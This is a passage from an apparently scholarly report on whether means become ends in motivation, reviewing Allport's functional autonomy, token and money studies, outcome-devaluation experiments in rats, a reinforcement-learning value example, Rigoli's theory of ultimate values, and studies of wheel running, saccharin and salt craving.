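Phobias are a better example of a lasting motive, because a frightened person will work hard to avoid something. W. E. Leonard traced his phobia to a locomotive that had terrified him in early childhood, and understanding this did not cure him. But he had never used his fear as a means to anything, so his case shows an emotion outlasting its cause rather than a means becoming an end.

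The experiments on interrupted tasks come closer to what Allport needs. People remembered unfinished tasks better than finished ones and went back to them despite considerable opposition, even when the tasks were trivial and they had taken them up casually. Someone who overcomes obstacles to finish a puzzle seems to want to finish it. But the want disappears once the puzzle is finished, and the person's original reason for starting, such as wanting to cooperate with the experimenter, may have applied throughout. The studies therefore suggest that a new want can form within minutes, but they don't show one lasting for years.

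Allport's claim that skills turn into interests is the closest to his main thesis. He reported that ability and interest always go together to some extent, and said researchers had repeatedly shown skills learned for an outside reason turning into interests. He named no study for this, and the correlation could equally arise because people practise what they already like. Last, he said that people with strong artistic interests notice more art news in a newspaper and respond faster to art-related words. This shows how widely an interest can influence someone, which matters to Ngo's idea of "power over" other goals, but it doesn't show where the interest came from.

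### Why most habits never become motives

McDougall had already raised the most serious objection to Woodworth. If mechanisms can turn into drives, then habits and skills should become stronger motives the more people practise them. Almost everyone has practised walking, speaking and dressing for decades, yet people mostly do these things for some other purpose.

The toy model in the previous section is wrong about walking, as it was about the dull job. Mill's explanation has the same problem, because walking has accompanied at least as many pleasures as money has.

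Allport accepted that Woodworth's formula was inadequate. He proposed that only a skill still being developed can act as a drive. Small children who are learning to walk or dress do these things for their own sake. A new driver wants to master the car, but once driving has become automatic, it is only a way to get somewhere. Allport thought some interests last because nobody ever finishes them. A scientist's problems are never completely solved, and a craftsman's skill is never perfect.

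This predicts that interest in a simple skill will be high during learning and fall once the skill is automatic. Noughts and crosses fits well, since children enjoy it until they discover how to force a draw.

But the answer doesn't fit Allport's own leading examples. The banker who misses the sea is not trying to perfect his seamanship, and Allport's city-dweller, who longs for the hills where he grew up, isn't practising anything. If the miser's hoard counts as incomplete because it can always grow, so does the total distance a person walks. Unless supporters define completion beforehand, they can describe any lasting interest as unfinished and any dull habit as perfected. Allport also admitted in a footnote that some people enjoy walking, talking or dressing for its own sake, and most of them presumably mastered these skills long ago.

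In *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961), Allport divided functional autonomy into two types. "Perseverative" autonomy covers addictions, routines and other behaviour that tends to repeat itself. "Propriate" autonomy covers interests and values that belong to the proprium, his term for the self. The online profile *Gordon Allport* describes the proprium as the parts of experience that a person regards as most essential, warm and central.

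The division is an improvement because it separates the rats from the student. It also provides another answer to McDougall, because few people think of getting dressed as an expression of who they are, and those who do often care a great deal about it.

Whether the division predicts anything depends on how researchers identify what belongs to the self. If the only evidence that chemistry is central to a student's identity is that she loves chemistry, the explanation is circular. A researcher could avoid this by asking first-year students how well the word "chemist" describes them, then checking years later who had kept up the subject without outside pressure. But students who already enjoyed chemistry would probably say the word described them better, so the study would also have to measure their enjoyment at the start.

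### Tokens that buy grapes

Money is an especially clear test of whether people come to value a means for its own sake, because they have little reason to like it apart from what it buys. Animal experiments are a stronger test, because the experimenter decides what a token is worth and can make it worthless.

In the 1930s, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at Yale to use a slot machine that delivered one grape per poker chip, as Natural History's *Pick from the Past* describes. Wolfe published his research in 1936, and J. T. Cowles published another study in 1937. According to Brosnan and de Waal (2005), this work and a later study showed that chimpanzees can connect a token with the value of a food reward and respond similarly to both.

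Some writers took the chimpanzees' behaviour as a sign of higher mental processes, with the chip serving as a symbol. B. F. Skinner disagreed and trained a rat to do something similar. He says in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* that he wanted to show that operant conditioning, in which rewards make an action more frequent, could explain the behaviour. He thought money worked in much the same way. An object that has accompanied many different rewards should become rewarding even when the person currently wants none of them. This is close to Mill's theory of association, without the appeal to happiness.

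The evidence from animals mostly goes against the idea that a means can outlast its purpose. In the usual experiments, a token can be exchanged for only one thing, and how much the animal wants the token depends on how much it wants that thing. If tokens stop producing food, animals gradually stop working for them. Allport himself noted that a dog will stop salivating at a bell unless food sometimes comes with it.

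There are exceptions. *Natural History* also describes an animal called Trader, which sometimes offered the experimenter worthless yellow chips, usually after eating a lot of its favourite food. It seemed to choose these chips deliberately, and the writer concluded that Trader liked making a deal for its own sake. In *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies*, birds that had learned to exchange tokens for food sometimes pushed other objects through the wire mesh when they had no tokens, although this had never earned them food during the study.

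Researchers who saw similar behaviour in ravens and capuchin monkeys suggested that the animals had come to enjoy exchanging. The crow researchers preferred a simpler explanation, that the birds had learned to associate handing something over with getting food. That explanation is less convincing for Trader, who was already full, but Trader may just have wanted the experimenter's attention. If Trader did enjoy the exchange, trading had become an end, and the chips were still a means to it.

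### Is money more than a tool?

In *Money as tool, money as drug*, the economic psychologists Lea and Webley (2006) used the name "Tool Theory" for the view that people want money only for what it buys. They added "Drug Theory", the view that money partly works by giving people an illusion of satisfying older instincts. They compared money to saccharin, which tastes sweet without providing the energy that sugar does. They suggested that the older instincts are to trade and to play with objects.

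They had no doubt that money is a powerful motivator. In a 1953 experiment, patients hung from a horizontal bar for as long as they could, averaging about 45 seconds. With strong urging, and hypnosis in some cases, they managed about 75 seconds. When the experimenter held out a five-dollar bill and promised it to anyone who beat their own record, the average rose to 110 seconds. But this shows only that money motivates strongly, which Tool Theory can easily explain, since five dollars in 1953 was worth about thirty in 2006.

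Much of their evidence against Tool Theory concerns other oddities in how people treat money. People remembered old British coins as larger than identical coins that had newer names and had lost value to inflation. People also often respond to the number on a pay slip rather than to what the pay will buy. These findings show that people don't treat money as an ideal economic agent would, but someone who forgets about inflation may still want money only for what it buys.

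Lea and Webley have a better argument from brain imaging. In one study, an immediate reward of tokens for an online bookshop activated areas associated with immediate pleasure, even though the books would take days to arrive. They argued that if people valued the tokens only for the books, the brain should have responded as it does to a delayed reward. But people are often pleased to get something they want only as a means. The woman in Yudkowsky's example, who wants penicillin only to cure her sister, would surely feel relief when someone handed it to her.

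The most direct evidence concerns currencies that have lost their value. Lea and Webley acknowledged that people lose interest in them very quickly, as Tool Theory predicts, but said the loss of interest is rarely total and mentioned anecdotes of people who keep devalued notes. In their reply, Romanowich and colleagues printed a photograph of a German woman in 1923 using banknotes as kindling. They argued that ordinary conditioning, including the fading of responses that are no longer rewarded, could explain everything Drug Theory was meant to explain. They wrote that tokens can keep some influence after losing their value, but that this influence is "typically fleeting".

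Lea and Webley answered that the conditioning theory assumes too much. Researchers had found it very difficult to link a token to more than one reward in animals, and had no good evidence that such a token would still motivate an animal that wanted none of the rewards. People in hospitals do work for tokens, but perhaps only because they already understand money. Later research has weakened the first point. Tan and Hackenberg (2015) describe an experiment in which pigeons earned green tokens they could exchange for food, red ones for water and white ones for either. The decisive test would be whether a pigeon still works for white tokens when it is neither hungry nor thirsty.

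Other replies questioned whether there was much to explain. Ross and Spurrett pointed out that true misers, who hoard money for its own sake and not for status or security, are extremely rare, and Lea and Webley agreed that they are unusual. Ross and Spurrett also complained that sex and food would count as both tools and drugs, so the two labels excluded nothing.

George Ainslie accepted that money has an emotional value beyond its uses but saw no need for special instincts to explain it. He thought money makes a good prize because it is hard to get and everybody competes for it. Ainslie knew people who were tempted to drive farther for cheaper petrol than the saving justified, because they enjoyed finding it. The search wouldn't have tempted them if it hadn't at least appeared to save them money, so their enjoyment depended on money's usefulness but wasn't limited to it. He expected a currency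 to lose its emotional value some time after it lost its usefulness. Walsh (2006) objected that the two theories leave no room for a rational attitude to money that isn't instrumental. For example, a shopkeeper who frames the first banknote she ever took is neither using it as a tool nor suffering from an illusion.

Lea and Webley counted functional autonomy as a kind of Drug Theory, although they called Allport's concept underspecified. But their own version of the theory would remove money as an example supporting him. If people like coins because coins resemble toys, or because trading is an instinct, then this liking existed alongside money's usefulness from the start, rather than developing from it.

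### How far the cases support persistence

Allport's examples of the mother and the student make it very plausible that people can keep valuing a means after its original purpose is gone, as the persistence prediction requires, and most people will know someone like them. Critics who stress habit can explain the rats and perhaps the pensioner, but habit doesn't explain well why a mother would give up her savings for her son.

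Ngo's account requires the new goal to develop because the activity served an earlier one. The best examples show only that the activity outlasted the earlier goal. The student may have discovered a subject he would have liked anyway, and the mother's love may be a delayed instinct. The means that last longest, such as chemistry, the sea and a child, also offer a great deal to enjoy or love, which may be why they last. Poker chips and paper marks offer almost nothing except what they buy, and they lose most of their attraction once they stop buying it.

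The toy model doesn't allow for this, because a goal in it keeps its own strength forever. One could add a rule that halves a goal's own strength each year once its original purpose has gone. The girl's 2.5 for mathematics would then fall to about 0.08 after five years, so she would have practically given it up. That rule might fit someone's attachment to a currency that has become worthless, but it can't describe a banker whose longing for the sea grows stronger. The rate of fading would have to differ between goals, and a supporter would need to explain what sets it without first checking which goals survived.

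A college could help settle the matter by assigning students to subjects at random. If crystallisation is correct, students who study a subject longer to satisfy their parents or the college should come to care about it more, even if they found it dull in the first week, and they should still care after the pressure stops. If the assignment only introduces students to subjects they were going to like anyway, their interest in the first few weeks should predict almost all of their later interest, and further years of compulsory study should add very little.

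## Rats that keep working for food they no longer want

Allport's rats kept taking a long route after learning a short one, but that alone doesn't show whether they wanted to take it. Psychologists later developed a better way to find out what a rat is working for, called outcome devaluation. They make a reward unwanted and then check whether the animal keeps doing what used to earn it.

### Making the food unwanted

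Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind that they did not have to work for. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the rest an aversion to the other food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the rats had worked for sucrose pellets, and the experimenters created the aversion by injecting lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

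The rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced no food. Those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. All the rats had learned to dislike one of the two foods, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general wariness of food can't explain the difference.

The test works only if the experimenters withhold the food. If pellets had kept arriving, a rat could have pressed the lever, tasted something disgusting and learned to stop pressing, which would show only that punishment works. To press less when no food came, a rat had to combine its knowledge that the lever produces these pellets with what it had separately learned, that they are now unpleasant.

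Comparing the two groups of rats shows how much of the pressing is done as a means to food. In the expected-utility formula, the aversion changes U, the worth of the pellets, but not P, the chance that pressing produces them. Suppose, for illustration, that the control rats press ten times a minute and the rats with the aversion press four times. Then six of the ten presses depended on wanting the food, and the other four need a different explanation. In the real experiments, too, rats with the aversion still pressed some, and the experimenters suspected that this was habit.

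Balleine and colleagues report response rates for a later experiment with sixteen thirsty rats. Each rat had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. In their only session with sugar, the rats performed the first action an average of 5.5 to 5.8 times a minute and the second 6.5 to 6.9 times. Eight rats had an injection that made them ill straight after the session, and the other eight had it six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar.

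The next day the rats could pull and press but got no sugar. Both groups responded less than in training, averaging under 3.5 responses a minute on each action. The rats that had fallen ill straight after the sugar performed the later action less often than the other group but the earlier action just as often. Once sugar was available again, these rats soon did less of both. So devaluation can immediately affect one step of a short sequence and not another.

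### When training makes the food irrelevant

In further experiments, Adams found that the aversion did not reduce pressing in rats that had had much more training. *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits* (Thrailkill and Bouton, 2014) summarises what became the standard view. After a little training, pressing is a goal-directed action, which depends on how much the animal currently wants the result. With a lot more training it can become a habit, triggered by the situation whether or not the animal still wants the result.

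*Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that had learned which of two levers to press in response to a particular signal. Some of them then developed an aversion to the sucrose pellets they had been earning. In a test without pellets, these rats chose the correct lever and pressed it about as much as the controls did. They pressed less only when the pellets came back.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence that a rat can press a lever for food it doesn't want. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats with an aversion to their reward pressed the lever as much as the controls but visited the food tray less. If they had still wanted the pellets, they should have checked the tray as often as the controls did.

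Whether rats keep working for food they no longer want depends on more than the amount of training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, thirteen rats pressed a lever to earn sugar solution or grain pellets. After one training session, they pressed less if they had just eaten their fill of the reward, but this effect disappeared after a few more sessions. By contrast, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* that their rats remained goal-directed after long training, and the goal's control over pressing even seemed to grow.

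The difference may depend on the reward schedule. On a ratio schedule, the rat gets a pellet after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast gets it twice as much food. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it, so pressing faster yields hardly any extra food. Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits develop when an animal no longer experiences the connection between how much it does and how much it gets. A well-trained rat that presses at a steady rate doesn't experience what happens when it stops.

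In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) trained two groups of rats on interval schedules for fifteen sessions each. A reward became available every 15 seconds on average for one group and every 90 seconds on average for the other. After the rats developed an aversion to one of the rewards, the 90-second group pressed less for it, but the 15-second group did not.

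This is a problem for any version of the practice prediction that counts only time spent, and for the toy model, which ignores the kind of practice. If habits are an early form of crystallisation, the model needs to specify which kinds of practice produce them. Otherwise, the behaviour of rats that keep working for food they no longer want isn't evidence about new goals.

### Learning what food is worth

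Rats that learn to press a lever for food pellets while hungry often keep pressing at the same rate after a large meal, unless they have already eaten those pellets on a full stomach. They seem to need to taste the pellets while full before they will press less for them. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine called this incentive learning.

It also happens with thirst. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes rats that had to learn by drinking it that sugar water is especially satisfying when they are thirsty. Without that experience they behaved as if they didn't know. (Sudden salt appetite, where animals seek out salt they have never needed before, seems to be an exception.)

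Balleine and colleagues describe a test of the same idea that used illness. If the taste of sugar simply becomes a warning of sickness, pairing the two once should be enough to reduce pressing. If incentive learning is necessary, the rat must also taste the sugar again and find it disgusting. The experimenters trained thirsty rats to press for sugar in one session and then made them ill. Only the rats that tasted the sugar again before the test pressed less.

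Robert Rescorla got a different result. His hungry rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another, and he paired one of the rewards with illness once. They then worked less for that reward, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues think the distance between the action and the food explains the difference in results. In their own earlier experiments, rats had to push open a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever, whereas Rescorla's rats had no panel.

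The experiment with two actions supports them. When the rats did not taste the sugar again, only the later action, which was nearer to the sugar, declined. In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill after the sugar, and half of them then tasted it again. Tasting it again reduced the earlier action but not the later one. Dickinson and Balleine (1994) had already proposed in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* that hunger and thirst influence actions through two processes. One works through cues the animal associates with food, and it seems to have the most effect on the actions closest to eating.

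So a rat partly has to learn the value even of food, a seemingly obvious end. A supporter of the single-kind model might welcome this, because it removes one apparent difference between ends and means. But learning how good pellets are is still different from learning what they lead to. In the formula, U and P remain different quantities even though an agent can learn both from experience.

Incentive learning can also look like habit. In one series of experiments, extensively trained rats kept pressing for pellets even after they had eaten them without being hungry. A follow-up traced this to how often the rats had eaten the pellets while hungry, not to how often they had pressed. When the experimenters let them eat more pellets on a full stomach, they pressed less. So the pressing had not become automatic. It still depended on how much the rats valued the food, which their long experience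 had firmly established.

### A light that borrows its value from food

Reinforcement learning, a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn from rewards, separates two things that ordinary talk of "value" runs together. Reward is the signal the agent receives now. Learned value is its estimate of the reward still to come. A simple rule for updating the estimate is:

V(s) becomes V(s) + a[r + gV(s′) − V(s)]

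Here V(s) is the learned value of the present situation, r is the reward the agent gets before moving on, and V(s′) is the learned value of the next situation. The learning rate, a, sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. The discount, g, makes later rewards count for less. The bracketed part is the surprise, which is how much better or worse things turned out than the agent expected.

Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, and then a rat reaches a tray and eats a pellet worth 1. All the values start at 0, with a = 0.5 and g = 0.9. On the first trial only the tray gains anything, because the light and the tone lead to situations that are still worth 0:

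V(tray) = 0 + 0.5 × [1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5

On the second trial the tone gains value because it leads to the tray:

V(tone) = 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225

On the third trial the light gains about 0.10 in value from the tone (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225). After many trials the values settle at 1 for the tray, 0.9 for the tone and 0.81 for the light. The lower half of the table shows what happens if the pellets then stop.

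| Trial | Light | Tone | Tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with food | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 with food | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 with food | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Many with food | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 without food | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 without food | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 3 without food | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Many without food | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two trials without food, the light still has all its value because the effect of the missing food hasn't reached it yet. An observer who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the rat had come to value the light for itself. Under this rule, unlike the toy model's, the light never gains any value of its own. Ordinary reward learning of this kind therefore delays a goal's loss of value, and crystallisation would require something more.

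The rule also preserves a version of the classical distinction, since r comes from the food and V is an estimate derived from r. But V(s′) enters the update in the same way as r, so a valued cue such as the light can strengthen an action that turns it on, even if that action never produces food.

The rat in this example stores a value for each situation. It could instead plan, by remembering that the light leads to the tone, the tone to the tray and the tray to a pellet, and calculating the light's value when needed. Suppose the experimenters take the rat somewhere else and make the pellets disgusting to it, so they are now worth −1. A rat that plans can immediately calculate that the light is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × (−1) = −0.81. A rat that relies on stored values still values the light at 0.81, and will correct this only by going through the sequence again.

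Rats that press the lever less in the test without food behave like the planner, at least if they have tasted the food since it changed. Rats that press as much as before behave like the agent with stored values, but they may equally have learned a direct link from the lever to pressing, with no value attached to either.

### A habit or a new want?

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it would refuse to eat supports the persistence prediction only if it wants to press. It may be pressing out of habit, like someone who drives to their old office on a Saturday without wanting to be there.

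Studies of brain damage in rats suggest that habits and goal-directed actions depend on two separable processes, rather than lying on one continuous scale. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex behave habitually even after little training, while rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area don't develop habits even after a lot of training. This doesn't show that the brain separates ends from means, because people can pursue both deliberately.

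An experimenter could test whether a rat has come to want the pressing itself by taking the lever away and seeing whether the rat works to get it back. The work would have to be something new, such as pulling a chain that returns the lever for a minute, because a habit of pressing can't explain why a rat learns to pull a chain. The rat should also have an aversion to the food, so that it isn't seeking the lever to get pellets.

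Even that would not be enough, because the lever might still have learned value from its past connection with food, as the light does in the table. The experiment would need to continue through many sessions without food to see whether the chain-pulling faded, as it would if the lever's value came only from that connection. If the rat kept pulling the chain, and gave up something else it liked to get to the lever, it would be reasonable to say that the rat now wanted to press. Testing the lever in a different cage would also help, since a habit may depend on the place where the animal learned it.

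We can apply the same test to the people in the previous section. If the banker's ship no longer sails and he learns to handle a yacht to get back to sea, he has more than a habit. If the pensioner's bank closes his account and he never gets round to opening another, he probably didn't love saving.

### Do people form habits in the laboratory?

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported a similar effect in people. Their participants pressed buttons to earn sweet and salty snacks, some for one day and others for three. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. In a test without food, the people with one day of training pressed less for the snack they were tired of, but those with three days did not.

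Other researchers have struggled to repeat this. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to make people more habitual by training them for longer. Two closely repeated the 2009 experiment, and the others used different tasks, including some in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant. Eva Pool and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment in four laboratories and reported in 2022 that the amount of training had no clear overall effect. In an unplanned analysis, people with low stress did seem to become more habitual with training, but this needs a new experiment to confirm it.

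A study of young children offers some support for Dickinson's explanation. The children performed actions that played cartoon clips. During training, some could choose between two actions, while others had only one available at a time. The children then watched one of the clips until they were bored with it. Afterwards, those who had been given a choice preferred the action that played the other clip, while the others performed both actions equally, even though the two groups had practised each action the same number of times.

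These results make it harder to dismiss every lasting human interest as a habit. If three days of button-pressing don't reliably make people ignore what they want, the student who is still reading chemistry at sixty probably isn't doing it automatically. But an adult who is full of crisps can easily work out that there is no point in pressing for more, and nobody can reproduce thirty years of daily practice in a laboratory. The results may therefore apply less well to long-term behaviour, such as saving a tenth of one's income.

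### Choosing without values

So far, we have assumed that both the rat and the expected-utility agent use numbers for how good things are. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), argue that the brain may usually choose without such numbers. By "value" they mean the worth of a particular item on a single scale that covers everything from food to free time. In reinforcement learning terms, they question the reward r rather than the expected future reward V, although they add that many learning methods don't calculate V either.

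Many neuroscientists believe in such a scale because the activity of some brain cells rises and falls with how much an animal seems to value an option. Hayden and Niv answer that attention, vigour and plans for movement also vary with value, so the cells may represent one of those instead. They also point out that people can consistently prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No assignment of numerical values to A, B and C can produce that pattern, but a rule of thumb can, such as comparing options on the most important feature and moving to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice.

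Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn directly what to do. A good result makes an animal more likely to repeat the action in that situation, and the animal doesn't need to record what the action or the result is worth. This resembles shard theory, in which reward strengthens responses. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to, such as when two options are close. Their paper is an argument about how to interpret existing evidence, not a new experiment.

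If Hayden and Niv are right, we shouldn't expect to find a list of terminal values stored in the brain. The distinction could still survive, because outcome devaluation doesn't require numerical values, only that a rat which used to take the pellet now refuses it and that this affects what the rat does with the lever. Their view may be a bigger problem for the single-kind model, which needs strengths that stay reasonably stable from one choice to the next, because they doubt that preferences are that stable. Ngo could use "power over" instead, since that relation can run in a circle as the preferences for A, B and C do, but he would then have to give up ranking goals by strength.

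### Alexander the Great chooses a purpose

Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, accepts that the brain represents values and tries to explain how people who start out valuing food and approval come to value causes such as conquest or truth. He proposes a hierarchy with three levels. Basic values, at the bottom, are experiences that feel good or bad largely without learning, including eating, pain, social esteem and the sight of someone else suffering. Contextual values, in the middle, are things that predict basic values in a certain setting, as a token predicts food inside a laboratory. Ultimate values, at the top, are general rules or goals that a person follows in every setting.

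Rigoli uses "ultimate" to mean abstract and independent of context, not last in a chain. Eating a yogurt isn't an ultimate value in this sense, even if it is the final step after opening the fridge and someone does it purely for the taste. In this report's terms, his basic values are terminal from the start, and his ultimate values begin as means to them.

Rigoli's main example is Alexander the Great, who might have devoted himself to conquest, philosophy or luxury. The action each purpose implies depends on the setting. On the battlefield, conquest means charging the enemy, and the other two mean running away. The table gives Rigoli's invented probabilities that each action will be rewarding.

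| Purpose | Battlefield | Palace | Public square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

The averages assume that Alexander expects to spend equal time in each place. In Rigoli's theory, the brain then infers which purpose is most likely, given that life turns out to be rewarding. If all three purposes were equally likely to begin with, conquest would get 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.37 + 0.37), or about 0.5, and the others about 0.25 each. Rigoli gives 0.7 for conquest, 0.1 for philosophy and 0.2 for luxury, so his Alexander must have started with unequal probabilities, though he chooses conquest in both cases.

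From then on he pursues conquest everywhere, even in the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding. Rigoli thinks the brain does this because following one good rule is simpler than working out what is best in every situation. Someone who never lies will sometimes be worse off for it, but has far fewer decisions to make. The theory gives a reason for means to become ends, which neither Mill's association nor Allport's examples really did.

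It also separates how hard people pursue a purpose from how happy it makes them. Rigoli suggests that people pursue a purpose vigorously when it seems much better than the alternatives, and that their mood depends on how much reward it brings. A believer who thinks the purpose of life is to atone through suffering may be both devoted and miserable. Strong cues can also interrupt the pursuit of an ultimate value. A man who lives for his family may still drink when he sees a bottle, and Alexander may choose luxury when he is surrounded by it.

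Rigoli's evidence that means become ends is weaker than his explanation of why they would. He relies on experiments in which animals learn actions that produce a token, even if those actions never lead to food. But as the example of the light shows, animals can learn to produce a cue even when all its value still derives from something else, and they usually stop working for tokens that can no longer be exchanged for anything. Rigoli illustrates his mathematical theory with made-up figures and has not tested it against anyone's actual choices.

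If the theory is right, it supports the single-kind model only in part. Nearly everything people live for would have grown out of a few basic values, consistent with the history prediction. But those basic values remain a separate kind, and ultimate values don't depend on practice. Alexander could settle on conquest before he had fought a battle, because everyone around him admired conquerors. To compare this theory with Ngo's, researchers could follow people who move to a society that despises what they used to live for. Rigoli would expect the young and the undecided to change their purpose most readily, while Ngo would expect the change to be hardest for people with the most other goals that depend on their old purpose.

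## Activities loved at the first try

According to the history prediction, everything people value for itself, apart from a few early values, once served an earlier goal. Yet some people seem to love an activity the first time they try it, before it has had time to serve any goal. The commenter who raised this objection to Ngo did not name such an activity. It is easy to invent a past purpose for a vague example, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count against the prediction.

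An activity counts as loved at the first try only if the person likes it strongly the first time she does it. It can't serve any goal she already has, even pleasing the friend who brought her along. It also can't closely resemble something she already values, since it's unsurprising when a keen skier loves snowboarding. The best measure of how strongly she likes it is probably what she would give up to do it again. Someone who calls a pottery class wonderful but never books another may only have been polite.

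Hardly any adult can be shown with certainty to meet these conditions, because nobody knows everything an adult has done and wanted. Animals provide cleaner evidence on this point because experimenters can control much of what an animal has experienced before.

### Puzzles, windows and wheels

Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer published an experiment in 1950 in which they put mechanical puzzles in the cages of eight rhesus monkeys. According to Zviran's *Monkeys Driven by Non-Biological Intrinsic Drive*, a summary by an Israeli consultancy, the monkeys began playing with the puzzles immediately. Nobody showed them the solution or rewarded them for finding it. On days 13 and 14, they solved the puzzle in under a minute two-thirds of the time. The monkeys made more mistakes when the experimenters then gave them raisins for solving it. The summary is short and second-hand, so its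 figures deserve less trust than the general result.

Robert Butler reported in 1953 that monkeys will also work for a view. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook figure based on a paper Butler wrote with Harlow in 1954, describes how monkeys in dimly lit quarters quickly learned to solve puzzles to get to a door overlooking the next room. Seeing a toy train was a strong incentive, stronger than seeing a bowl of fruit.

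The monkeys weren't working for food, but what they did value is less clear. A puzzle and a toy train have little in common except that both were new and gave the monkeys something to explore. Humphrey (1972), who studied what rhesus monkeys like to look at, pointed out that a preference for one sight over another doesn't show why the animal has it. The animal may find the sight interesting without finding it pleasant. A monkey in a dim box may also be so bored that almost anything would interest it. These experiments are therefore better evidence of a general curiosity than of a love of puzzles.

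The same doubt about captivity applies to mice that run in wheels, and some researchers regard the running as a kind of neurosis. Meijer and Robbers (2014), in *Wheel running in the wild*, tested this by putting wheels where wild mice live, one in a green urban area and one in dunes closed to the public. Each wheel stood beside a food tray and a camera, in a cage that small animals could enter and leave freely. Mice ran in the urban wheel 734 times in the first 24 months and in the dune wheel 232 times in 20 months. Rats, shrews, frogs and slugs also turned the wheels. A fifth of the mice's runs lasted more than a minute, and the longest lasted 18 minutes. Some mice left the wheel and returned within minutes.

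The researchers then stopped providing food at the urban site for more than a year. They recorded another 62 runs by mice, 36 of them by animals so small that they were probably born too late to have encountered the food. Visits fell, but the share of visits that included running rose by 42%. That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because mice that came only to eat would have stopped visiting. The runs by young mice are stronger evidence, but the researchers didn't follow individual mice, so they couldn't tell whether a small mouse on the film had visited before.

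Laboratory rodents also want to run, and don't do it only out of habit. *A red nucleus–VTA glutamate pathway underlies exercise reward* reports that they will learn a task to gain access to a wheel and prefer places where they have run. Running on a wheel takes them nowhere, although the same paper notes that running takes wild animals to food, water and mates, and away from danger.

Mice evolved to enjoy running because it helped them find food, but a young mouse in a wheel need not be looking for food. Someone could defend the history prediction by counting evolutionary functions as earlier goals. But every innate liking presumably evolved for some reason, so the prediction could then never fail.

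### Sweet water that does not feed

Saccharin tastes sweet, but it provides no energy and passes through the body chemically unchanged. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that rats still prefer it to water and will learn a task to get it. They also found that this liking didn't fade, as it should have if rats liked saccharin only because it reminded them of sweet things that had fed them. An animal's interest in tokens, for example, fades once the tokens no longer buy food.

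Colavita (1968), in *Saccharine preference in rats as a function of age and early experience*, tested five groups of rats that differed in their age at the first test and their age when they left their mothers. Both ages affected how strongly the rats preferred saccharin to water, but earlier experience of saccharin made little or no difference. Rats that had saccharin for 165 days in a row showed no sign of tiring of it. Colavita concluded that the sweet taste is rewarding in itself and that the strength of the preference depends on the rat's maturity.

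Newborn rats prefer saccharin solution to lactose solution, although their mother's milk contains 2.8% lactose. If they had learned to like sweetness by drinking milk, they should prefer lactose. Valenstein and Weber, in *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin*, summarised this evidence but warned against assuming that saccharin does nothing in the body. They gave rats an insulin dose that killed about half of untreated animals, along with saccharin solution, glucose solution or water. Across nine tests with 154 rats in the saccharin and water groups, significantly more of the rats that drank saccharin died than of those that drank water. The researchers suggested that saccharin might make the body release insulin or might slow the breakdown of insulin.

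So saccharin may have a hidden physical effect, and we can't be certain that a rat gets only the taste from it. But it is hard to see why a drop in blood sugar would reward a hungry rat. Valenstein later found that rats kept on short rations for thirty days could prefer saccharin to a weak glucose solution that would have fed them, although this doesn't always happen.

### A sudden craving for salt

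In the saccharin experiments, the rats liked the taste all along. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, made rats want something they had only ever found disgusting. Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube would put a salt solution as concentrated as the Dead Sea into their mouths. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

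After at least fifty pairings of lever and salt, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies behave as if they were short of sodium, a state none of them had been in before. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing, so the change wasn't a general interest in levers.

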